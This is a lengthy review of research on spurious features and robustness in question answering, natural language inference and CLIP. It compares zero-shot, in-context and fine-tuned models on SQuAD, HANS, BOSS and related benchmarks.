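Jia and Liang added a sentence to each SQuAD passage. Average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when they used whichever sentence hurt each model most, and to 46.6 when they chose one at random. With a random sentence, people's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The models clearly relied on overlapping words, but a model could learn this habit without SQuAD's labels, because in most texts a sentence that shares many words with a question is a sensible place to look for the answer.

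The position of the answer is a more obvious artefact. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers (32%) were in the first sentence of the paragraph. When they trained BERT on only those examples, it scored 37.5 on the ordinary development set, against 85.1 when trained on the same number of random examples. The biased model scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was not.

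However, BERT showed almost no position bias after training on all of SQuAD, scoring 88.7 on answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. The answer came later in two thirds of the training examples, which was apparently enough to correct the bias. Position bias therefore probably explains little of the accuracy that fully fine-tuned models lose on other datasets.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three shortcuts for finding an answer: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only name or number of the expected type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on examples that all three shortcuts solve, then tested them on examples that only one shortcut solves. Both models did best on examples where looking in the first sentence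 worked.

They then varied the share of counterexamples in a training set of 5,000. BERT did equally well with and without the position cue when 70% of the training examples contradicted it, which is close to the 68% in SQuAD. For word matching and type matching, it did better on examples with the cue at almost every share of counterexamples. This is roughly the reverse of what Lovering and colleagues found for grammar, where spurious features that were easier to extract needed more counterexamples. Part of the remaining gap may not come from shortcuts, since a question that closely matches one sentence is easier for any reader.

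### A comparison of 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion weights, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. The other datasets include questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, film plots, science textbooks, medical articles and Chinese school exams in English. All but the zero-shot models used SQuAD training examples, either in the prompt or to adjust their weights.

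The study measured effective robustness against the trend of fully fine-tuned span predictors. Nearly all models scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. The fine-tuned span predictors followed the same trend regardless of architecture. Training only a small part of the model's weights made no noticeable difference, and neither did two training methods designed to improve robustness.

Zero-shot and in-context models were well above this trend. They did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score, much as zero-shot CLIP did with images. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but only about the same on the other datasets. So being above the trend does not mean that zero-shot and in-context models were the best choice for new data.

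The robustness of few-shot fine-tuned models depended on the fine-tuning method. Models that learned span prediction from a few examples followed much the same trend as fully fine-tuned models, while those given prompt-based fine-tuning were more robust. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument, in which fewer labels mean fewer artefacts. The few-shot span predictors had seen hardly any of SQuAD's labels, yet they were no more robust than models trained on the full dataset.

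The number of labels did matter for GPT models with prompt-based fine-tuning. As Awadalla and colleagues increased the training set from 16 to 1,024 examples, these models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. The argument predicts this for a model that can already do the task to some extent without labels. Two of the GPT models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were also more robust than the other few-shot models with prompt-based fine-tuning. But both have over a billion weights, more than any of the others, so their size or architecture may explain the difference.

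### Why the output layer might matter

Awadalla and colleagues suggest that a model trained on 16 examples keeps some of its zero-shot robustness if it still generates text. It can already answer questions to some extent, and training only adjusts this ability. A span predictor's new layer starts without this ability, so a span predictor trained on the same examples depends more on any cue they share.

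Few-shot training may also end after a model has learned a shortcut but before it has learned to recognise paraphrases. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) found that models learned to answer questions solvable by a shortcut earlier than questions that require recognising a paraphrase. If a new layer first learns that answers are often names near words from the question, a small training set may not teach it much more. This evidence is only suggestive, because early training on a large dataset differs from training on a small one.

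Span prediction may also make the position cue particularly easy to learn, since the model's training target is a position. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentence order in their biased training set, BERT's score rose from 37.5 to 81.9. They did not run the same experiment on a generative model, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the output layer.

*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022), however, compared generative models with models that predict spans and found that the span-predicting models generalised better to new domains. It even got strong results by predicting spans with the encoder of T5, a model designed to generate text. Generating answers is therefore not always more robust, and its advantage in the few-shot results may depend on having so few labels that pretraining still largely determines how the model answers.

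### Exceptions and confounds

The pattern did not hold on every dataset. New-Wiki contains newly collected questions about Wikipedia, the same source as SQuAD, and all models did nearly as well on it as on SQuAD. Because accuracy dropped so little, zero-shot prediction could not show much advantage there.

SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from Google searches. On this dataset, most zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness, but GPT-J and the largest OPT model still had some. For fine-tuned models, improvements on SQuAD brought smaller gains on SearchQA than on other datasets.

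On DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they scored above about 70 on SQuAD. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found a similar bend when they varied model size, training steps and the number of examples. Scores on other question-answering datasets rose slowly until models reached a certain SQuAD score, then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn spurious features first and the task later. If so, more labels can make a model more robust once it gets past the first stage. A bend also makes effective robustness harder to measure, because a single straight line may predict the wrong score for models at one end of the range.

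Model size confounds the comparison between in-context learning and fine-tuning, because people use in-context learning mainly with very large models, which are expensive to fine-tune. Size was not strongly related to robustness among the fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, but those were much smaller than the largest in-context models. The model families also differed in their training text, some of which may have been closer to the 15 test datasets. The comparison is therefore less controlled than the one within CLIP.

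Using SQuAD as the only reference dataset may also make models that did not train on it look more robust, as Shi and colleagues found with images.

SQuAD also seems to be easier than many of the alternatives. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a T5 model with 11 billion weights scored 71.6 on NaturalQuestions, the dataset it was trained on, but 88.8 on SQuAD. An OPT model with 13 billion weights, trained on SQuAD, scored 91.3 on SQuAD but only 66.5 on NewsQA. Part of any drop from SQuAD to another dataset may reflect harder questions or less predictable answers rather than spurious features.

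Harder questions don't fully explain the models' lower scores. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) introduced four of the 15 datasets and tested people on them. The fitted trend for models was 3.8 points below equal performance on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People scored far above the trend on all three, so a careful reader can answer many of the questions that models got wrong.

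Awadalla and colleagues did not test for specific artefacts, such as word overlap or the position of the answer, so their results don't show that zero-shot and in-context models ignore them. The results fit the idea that these models rely less on SQuAD's quirks, but the models may instead be more familiar with other kinds of text, or less tied to SQuAD's conventions about where an answer should begin and end.

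### BOSS and the first chat models

Yuan and colleagues thought that many earlier robustness tests were too easy because the test datasets resembled the training datasets. For each task, their benchmark, BOSS, pairs a large and varied ID dataset with OOD datasets that differ from it in source and meaning and that cause a large drop in a fine-tuned model's accuracy. For question answering, the ID dataset is SQuAD, and the OOD datasets are AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA.

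The table gives F1 scores. The two T5 models were trained on all of SQuAD, and the others are general-purpose language models from Meta and OpenAI.

| Model | Use of SQuAD's labels | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Full fine-tuning | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| T5-3B | Full fine-tuning | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | None | 59.0 | 30.2 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
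| text-davinci-003 | None | 83.7 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 63.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Examples in the prompt | 82.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 81.2 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 64.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Examples in the prompt | 82.8 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better for in-distribution data and that language models with in-context learning are better for out-of-distribution data. In question answering, the out-of-distribution result depends almost entirely on SearchQA. Averaged over the three out-of-distribution datasets, zero-shot text-davinci-003 scored 58.0 and fine-tuned T5-3B scored 52.9. Without SearchQA, text-davinci-003 averages 55.1 and T5-3B averages 61.9.

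Large language models may have an advantage on SearchQA because they can answer many quiz questions from their pretraining and depend less on the supplied text. That would also fit the earlier exception that only GPT-J and the largest OPT model kept their extra robustness on this dataset. Yuan and colleagues warn more generally that the language models may have been pretrained on some of the test data, which would inflate their scores.

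The smaller T5 model scored 29.4 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, and zero-shot text-davinci-003 scored 28.9 points lower. If text-davinci-003 learned little from SQuAD's labels, spurious features in those labels can't explain most of its drop. NewsQA is probably harder, or its annotators chose answers differently.

On AdversarialQA, zero-shot text-davinci-003 lost 28.2 points and the smaller T5 lost 42.0, as we would expect if T5 relied more on SQuAD's artefacts. But AdversarialQA's question writers were trying to defeat question-answering models, including BERT and RoBERTa, so the dataset may be especially hard for fine-tuned models.

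### More recent language models

*Question* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) compared newer language models with three models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the model should recognize as unanswerable from the passage. The prompts for the newer models included one worked example. On SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.7, compared with 82.4 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Llama beat all the fine-tuned models on three of five other datasets, tested with 1,000 questions from each. But it is more than 500 times the size of that RoBERTa, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of avoiding fine-tuning on labels.

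The detailed results show how much of the in-distribution difference can come from conventions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored only 47.2 overall. On questions that had an answer, it scored 80.8, almost the same as RoBERTa's 81.4. But it declined only 13.7% of the unanswerable questions, while RoBERTa declined 83.5%. Declining unanswerable questions is part of the task, and one answerable example in the prompt does little to teach it. A model that scores low on SQuAD 2.0 because it failed to follow the instructions can also look more robust than it is.

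*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested a smaller kind of shift by replacing SQuAD's passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. On the full edited test sets, fine-tuned models lost only about 1% of their F1 on average. The researchers then collected edited passages that had caused errors in fine-tuned models and gave them to zero-shot language models. On one of these sets, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 87.6% to 73.9%.

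Passages that mislead fine-tuned models also tend to mislead models that receive no labelled examples. Some of these shared errors may come from the edits. When annotators checked 210 edited passages that had caused errors, people could still find the right answer in only 86%. Because of how the passages were selected, the results also don't show which kind of model is more robust overall.

A second study, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), examined eight models whose training text is public. The researchers measured how similar each edited passage was to the Wikipedia text in a model's training data, and excluded questions that the model could answer without the passage. Zero-shot accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On SQuAD 2.0, it fell by an average of about 8 percentage points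 for every 0.1 drop in similarity (a slope of 83.5). Human accuracy did not consistently decline on the four datasets where the researchers tested people.

This suggests that a zero-shot model also has a kind of in-distribution data, the text it saw in pretraining. Avoiding SQuAD's labels does not remove the model's dependence on that text. The eight models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion weights, so larger models may be less sensitive to edits.

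Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, tested shortcuts more directly by having GPT-4 edit passages to add cues that previous research had linked to wrong answers. GPT-4's own F1 fell by 15% when it answered questions about the edited passages. A model can therefore follow such cues without being fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset for the experiment, but the result does not show whether a fine-tuned model would have done worse.

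The newest evidence on position is more encouraging. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. Models with fewer than 32 billion weights strongly favoured certain positions, especially in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, showed almost no such bias. These tests don't directly repeat the SQuAD experiments, because they varied the position of answer options and documents rather than the position of a span within one paragraph.

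## Does the pattern hold for inference and sentiment tasks?

In question answering, models given few or no SQuAD labels often looked more robust, but the main comparison did not test for any particular spurious feature. Natural language inference allows a more direct test because it has a challenge set for one of its best-known spurious cues. Labels made one model less robust to that cue, but broader experiments on inference and sentiment found no general rule that fewer labels improve robustness.

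### The word-overlap heuristic and HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that inference models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. A model using this rule would correctly conclude that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it would also wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

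Their challenge set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
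| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. HANS therefore has 30,000 pairs, and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment".

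In MultiNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Tu and colleagues counted 727 exceptions, presumably because the two teams matched words differently. In 133 of McCoy's 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these pairs right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

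McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one. BERT got 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" right, but none of the pairs that swap subject and object. Similarly, in *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI after ordinary training, but 9.5% on the overlap pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

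### The same model before and after seeing labels

BERT in these experiments had a new output layer and was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, asked whether a prompted model would avoid the rule. They used RoBERTa-large and the same kind of prompt as Gao and colleagues, in which the model fills a gap between the two sentences with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". They tested the model zero-shot, then after prompt-based fine-tuning on 16 to 512 examples per label.

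They repeated this with SNLI and with Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Each dataset had its own challenge set of pairs with high word overlap. For SNLI, this was the Scramble Test, which includes pairs that swap "the woman" and "the man" in a comparison. For Quora, it was PAWS, which includes pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The last two columns of the table show F1, and the rest show accuracy.

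| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| The same, with a penalty on moving the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning, 512 per label | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

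The labels made the model much better on all three datasets but worse on all three challenge sets. The change was clearest on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where accuracy reached 100% on pairs that support the overlap rule and fell below 10% on pairs that contradict it.

Utama and colleagues found the same pattern with three other prompts, and with three smaller or older models, though those models' scores had less room to fall. BERT-base fell from 55.9% to 50.1% on HANS. They also checked whether the number of training steps explained the drop, since a larger sample means more steps. A model trained on 32 examples per label for as many steps as one pass over 512 per label still did better on HANS. The number of labelled examples therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training.

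Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, got an even more extreme result from the same model with 16 MultiNLI examples per label. The model was right on 98.7% of the HANS pairs that support the rules and 7.4% of those that contradict them. They also shuffled the words within the HANS sentences, which destroys the meaning but keeps the overlap. On the lexical overlap pairs, accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 92.3% where the rule works and from 9.3% to 6.8% where it fails, so the model was hardly using word order.

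The results on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, were different. In some COPA questions, words in the answer choices give away the right one. With up to 32 training examples, the model did about equally well on questions with and without such words (77.7% and 76.8% at 32 examples). With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% and 80.0%. We would expect this if models pick up common cues such as overlap almost at once and need more examples to learn cues from individual words. The gap is small, though, and based on only three training runs per sample size.

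Kavumba and colleagues also found a 31-point gap between MultiNLI pairs with and without cues in the hypothesis, but that figure is harder to trust. They sorted the pairs with a RoBERTa model that supposedly saw only the hypotheses, yet it scored 90.1%. RoBERTa-large scored 89.3% with both sentences in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022). So the pairs "without cues" may be the hardest ones in the dataset.

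### Could a lean towards one answer explain the zero-shot score?

Zero-shot RoBERTa-large got only about half of MultiNLI right, so its 62.6% on HANS might reflect a tendency to answer "no" or "maybe" rather than any understanding of the sentences. The scoring method makes this plausible, because Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No" to score non-entailment. If the model gives "Yes" 40%, "Maybe" 35% and "No" 25%, its answer counts as non-entailment even though "Yes" is the most likely word of the three. McCoy and colleagues had used the most likely label and found that adding the probabilities made little difference, because their models nearly always gave one label more than 50%. A zero-shot model is probably less confident, so adding them could matter more.

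A lean of this kind can raise accuracy on the half of HANS where the rules fail, but not on the whole set. Let a be the share of entailed pairs that the model calls entailment, and b the share of non-entailed pairs that it calls entailment. The two halves are equally large, so

accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

A model that favors one answer regardless of the sentences has a = b and scores 50%, however strongly it favors that answer. The zero-shot accuracy of 62.6% means that a is 25.2 points higher than b, and the accuracy of 54.8% after fine-tuning means that the difference is 9.6 points. The zero-shot model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of pair to some extent, and it distinguished them less after fine-tuning.

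A lean toward one answer could still explain part of the fall in accuracy. For example, a fine-tuned model might give every entailed pair a probability of entailment above 90%, and every non-entailed pair a probability between 60% and 89%. It ranks the pairs perfectly but answers "entailment" to all of them, so it scores 50% on a balanced test set. This is just as bad for a user as lost knowledge, but a lean would be much easier to correct, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

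The zero-shot result is also less impressive than it looks beside the MultiNLI score, because random guessing gets 50% on HANS, which has two labels, and about 33% on MultiNLI, which has three. A score of 62.6% still means more than one error in every three pairs. The calculation above does not apply to PAWS, where one label is much more common than the other, so a lean toward one label could affect its results more.

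### Keeping the weights close to where they started

Utama and colleagues thought that fine-tuning made the model forget something useful from pretraining. To limit this, they added a penalty for changing the weights:

loss = α · L + (1 − α) · (λ / 2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L is the usual loss on the labelled examples, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after pretraining. λ is 5,000, so moving a single weight 0.01 from its pretrained value adds 0.25 to the penalty before multiplying by 1 − α. α rises during training and passes 0.5 after 60% of the steps, so the penalty matters most early on and L dominates towards the end.

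With 512 examples per label, the penalty raised accuracy on HANS from 54.8% to 60.2%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost during fine-tuning. MultiNLI accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The method also helped on the other two challenge sets, and its benefit on HANS was largest at around 32 examples per label.

Freezing some of the weights worked less well. When Utama and colleagues froze the lowest 18 of the model's 24 layers, it scored 61.6% on HANS but only 76.5% on MultiNLI, and it did worse on the Scramble Test than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 6 or 12 layers did not improve the HANS score.

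### Sample efficiency on fourteen datasets

HANS consists of artificial sentences about one family of cues. Liu and colleagues tested the broader prediction that models which need fewer labels should be more robust, using 14 datasets of inference, sentiment and question answering. They tried three ways of raising sample efficiency and compared models at the same ID accuracy:

| Change to the model | Robustness in inference | Robustness in sentiment | Robustness in question answering |
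|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based instead of standard fine-tuning | Better, up to about 1,000 examples | Better, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pretraining text | Better | Better | Little change |

These figures are averages over the OOD datasets. Sample efficiency improved in every case, but for prompts only with small training sets, so the prediction held in only some cells of the table.

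The first comparison used BERT-base. Prompt-based fine-tuning beat standard fine-tuning when labels were scarce, and its advantage steadily shrank as the training set grew. This matches the expectation that a prompt helps less as the model learns from more labels. But some pairs of datasets did not show the advantage. When the model was trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, prompts reduced the number of labels it needed without making it more robust. The two datasets share many artefacts, so avoiding them may have brought little benefit.

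The sentiment datasets may have a similar problem. IMDb, SST-2 and Amazon all contain film or television reviews, and words such as "amazing" predict praise in all three. These tests therefore can't show whether a model has learned to rely on such words.

The zero-shot results fit the original argument least well. Liu and colleagues gave zero-shot prompts to BERT-base and to text-davinci-001, a much larger model from OpenAI. Zero-shot performance lay on or below the trend line for prompt-based fine-tuning. If labels were the main source of fragility, a model that had seen none should have been above the line. One explanation for BERT-base is that it barely managed the task without labels, and a model close to guessing on both datasets has little room to be above any line. This explanation fits the larger model less well, though differences in size and pretraining make that model hard to compare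 with a line fitted to BERT.

To study the effect of model size, Liu and colleagues compared five versions of BERT with 2 to 24 layers. For pretraining, they compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In question answering, they trained the models on SQuAD or NaturalQuestions and tested them on sources that included quiz questions, biomedical questions, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Larger models and those with more pretraining needed fewer labels but did no better on the new sources than other models with the same in-distribution score. This agrees with Awadalla and colleagues, whose fully fine-tuned models followed one trend regardless of architecture. There were exceptions on individual datasets, and more pretraining did help on the biomedical questions.

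The results are probably mixed because a model can need fewer labels for two reasons. It may already understand much of the task, or it may quickly learn the dataset's cues. Both raise in-distribution accuracy early, but only understanding the task should help on other data.

### In-context learning and fine-tuning with the same model

Several studies had found in-context learning more robust than fine-tuning, usually by comparing a huge model with a small one. In one comparison, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 77.6% on MultiNLI and 75.3% on HANS with in-context learning, and the fine-tuned model was 500 times smaller.

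Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed this difference by giving fine-tuning and in-context learning the same number of labelled examples, 16 in the main experiments. They tested seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. The examples came from RTE or from MultiNLI without its neutral pairs, and the OOD test was the lexical overlap part of HANS. They repeated each experiment with ten random sets of examples. The fine-tuning was prompt-based and made 40 passes over the 16 examples.

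In-context learning scored close to 50% on HANS for most model sizes. The largest model averaged 60.5% with examples from RTE and 56.7% with examples from MultiNLI, where only four of ten runs did well. The smallest fine-tuned models also did badly, but fine-tuned models improved sharply at 6.7 billion parameters.

How much better fine-tuning looks depends on which checkpoint, or version of the model from during training, is tested. Mosbach and colleagues tried choosing the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, the last checkpoint, and the one with the best accuracy on HANS itself. The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored on HANS than in-context learning with the same model.

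| Weights in the model | RTE, checkpoint chosen by RTE accuracy | RTE, checkpoint chosen by HANS accuracy | MultiNLI, checkpoint chosen by MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI, checkpoint chosen by HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS accuracy favours fine-tuning, because the same examples are used to help choose the model and then to test it. In-context learning has no checkpoints to choose from. Choosing the checkpoint without HANS is fairer, and fine-tuning then still wins at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but the two methods are about equal at 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats in-context learning in the 30-billion model, but on HANS that holds only if HANS accuracy is used to choose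 the checkpoint.

They point out that 50 random HANS examples were enough to identify good checkpoints, since accuracy on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. That makes the method more practical, but it requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. It also takes 50 extra labelled examples, which is a lot when the main experiments used only 16 for training.

The finding held across more than one family of models. Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights were trained on RTE and selected by RTE accuracy. Fine-tuning was 5 to 8 points better on HANS at three of the five sizes and about equal at the other two. Prompt-based fine-tuning also did better overall than fine-tuning with a new output layer, as it had for RoBERTa. More labelled examples raised larger OPT models' accuracy on HANS, the opposite of what Utama and colleagues had found. The smallest models' accuracy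 on HANS stayed low.

These results undermine the claim that fine-tuning is inherently less robust than in-context learning. They provide little evidence about zero-shot prompting, because both methods used 16 labeled examples. Fine-tuning also didn't have to do well to match in-context learning here. When selected by MultiNLI accuracy, the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored only about 57% on HANS, where guessing gets 50%. The paraphrase experiments were even less informative, because most models did worse on the Quora data than they would have by always giving the most common answer. On PAWS, that strategy scores 71.8%, only slightly below the 73.7% that GPT-3 had achieved with in-context learning.

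### Later comparisons

Broader tests have found that prompted models lose less accuracy in new domains, but are not always more accurate. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) compared fine-tuned models with models given a few examples in the prompt, on several tasks including inference and sentiment analysis. On average, accuracy fell less between domains for the few-shot models, especially GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the fine-tuned models were more accurate than all the few-shot models outside the GPT family, in both the original domain and new ones. The GPT models overtook them in new domains on only some tasks, including sentiment analysis. Adding examples to the prompt usually raised accuracy in both domains, but sometimes slightly widened the gap between them.

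More capable models have largely stopped making the simplest error in HANS, which is to assume that a sentence entails any hypothesis built from its words. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), zero-shot GPT-4 was right on every lexical overlap pair where that assumption fails. It scored 73.5% on the corresponding subsequence pairs and 80.0% on the constituent pairs. With three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, those scores were 71.3% and 92.0%, so the examples did not have a consistent effect.

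These comparisons use public datasets that may have been in the models' pretraining data. Two studies avoided this problem by creating new material. One of them, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), gave models new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that in-context learning generalised better than fine-tuning in some cases.

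Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages in which a set of rules generates strings of symbols. One rule, for example, writes part of a string as either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The models received valid strings, in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and then had to distinguish new valid strings from versions with one symbol added, deleted or replaced. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a random valid string than to a random invalid one. It depends only on how the model ranks the strings, so a general lean towards one answer can't affect it.

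Across 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually beat prompting on the language the models had learned. To test out-of-distribution performance, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the language's rules, for instance replacing "1 2 3" with "1 3 2". The two methods did about equally well on the changed languages, and both did well only on the closest one. Fine-tuning's advantage did not carry over, much as the best fine-tuned models in the SQuAD comparison had a large lead on SQuAD and almost none elsewhere. However, Ghosh and colleagues' experiment has no planted spurious feature and no task description that a model could understand in advance, so it leaves out the main reason to expect prompting to do better.

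When Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MultiNLI, fine-tuning did better than prompting both on genres in the training data and on new ones. The new genres still contain the artefacts that MultiNLI's crowd workers introduced, so this test doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught the models to use them. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that some earlier studies fine-tuned their models too little. Awadalla and colleagues, for example, made only two to five passes over the data.

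### Why the studies disagree

Mosbach and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Utama and colleagues to model size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million weights. Size probably matters, but RoBERTa-large can do very well on HANS. When Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned it on all of MultiNLI, it was right on 81.4% of the overlap pairs that contradict the rule after one pass and 92.4% after six. Its MultiNLI accuracy rose by only 1.5 points over the same period, so ordinary testing would not have shown most of the change.

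Adding labels can first harm a model and later repair it. RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% on HANS with no labels and 54.8% with about 1,500. With all 393,000, it reached 96% on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The likely reason is that small samples contain too few counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 in MultiNLI, so a random sample of 1,500 pairs contains one on average. Extra passes over such a sample add no new counterexamples, and they did not help the model in Utama and colleagues' experiments. Six passes over the full dataset show the model all 261 counterexamples six times.

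The overall improvement varied by model. Between the first and sixth pass, BERT-base rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on the contradicting pairs but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on the supporting ones, so its average rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. It had mostly stopped following the rule without learning what to do instead. On PAWS, even the best model that Bandel and colleagues trained got only 42% of the contradicting pairs right.

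Larger models seem to need fewer exceptions. Bandel and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining, because large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were much better than small ones at predicting unusual sentences but only slightly better at predicting common ones. That explanation would also fit Lovering and colleagues' finding that a model relies on the right feature when pretraining has made it easy to extract. It could explain why OPT models with billions of weights did reasonably well on HANS after 16 examples, but this is a guess, since OPT and RoBERTa also differ in architecture and training text.

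The studies also measure different things. Utama and colleagues compared the raw HANS accuracy of one model before and after training on labeled examples. Liu and colleagues compared models with equal in-distribution accuracy, mostly on natural shifts where the spurious cues may still predict the label. A zero-shot model can lose less accuracy because of a particular cue and still have no advantage on average, especially if it does the task poorly. Mosbach and colleagues compared two ways of using the same 16 labels, so fine-tuning could match in-context learning even if both were less robust than a good zero-shot model.

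## Which spurious features does a zero-shot model bring from its own training?

A zero-shot model isn't trained on a dataset's labels, but the text or images it did learn from have regularities of their own. In a footnote to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can exploit any spurious correlation that its pretraining data shares with the test data. If most photographs of ducks on the web show water, CLIP can learn to connect the two without seeing a labelled dataset. The cue would then help on any test with the same pattern and cause errors only on pictures that break it.

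### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as sparrows. In the training set, waterbirds usually appear on water, so a model trained on it can learn to rely on the background. Zero-shot CLIP does not use this training set, so if it relies on the background, it must have learned to do so during pretraining.

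Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The exact gaps depend on the researchers' unusual method, which matched each part of a picture separately with the names of birds and the word "background", then based the prediction only on the parts that did not match "background". The researchers note that the results also vary substantially with the choice of prompts.

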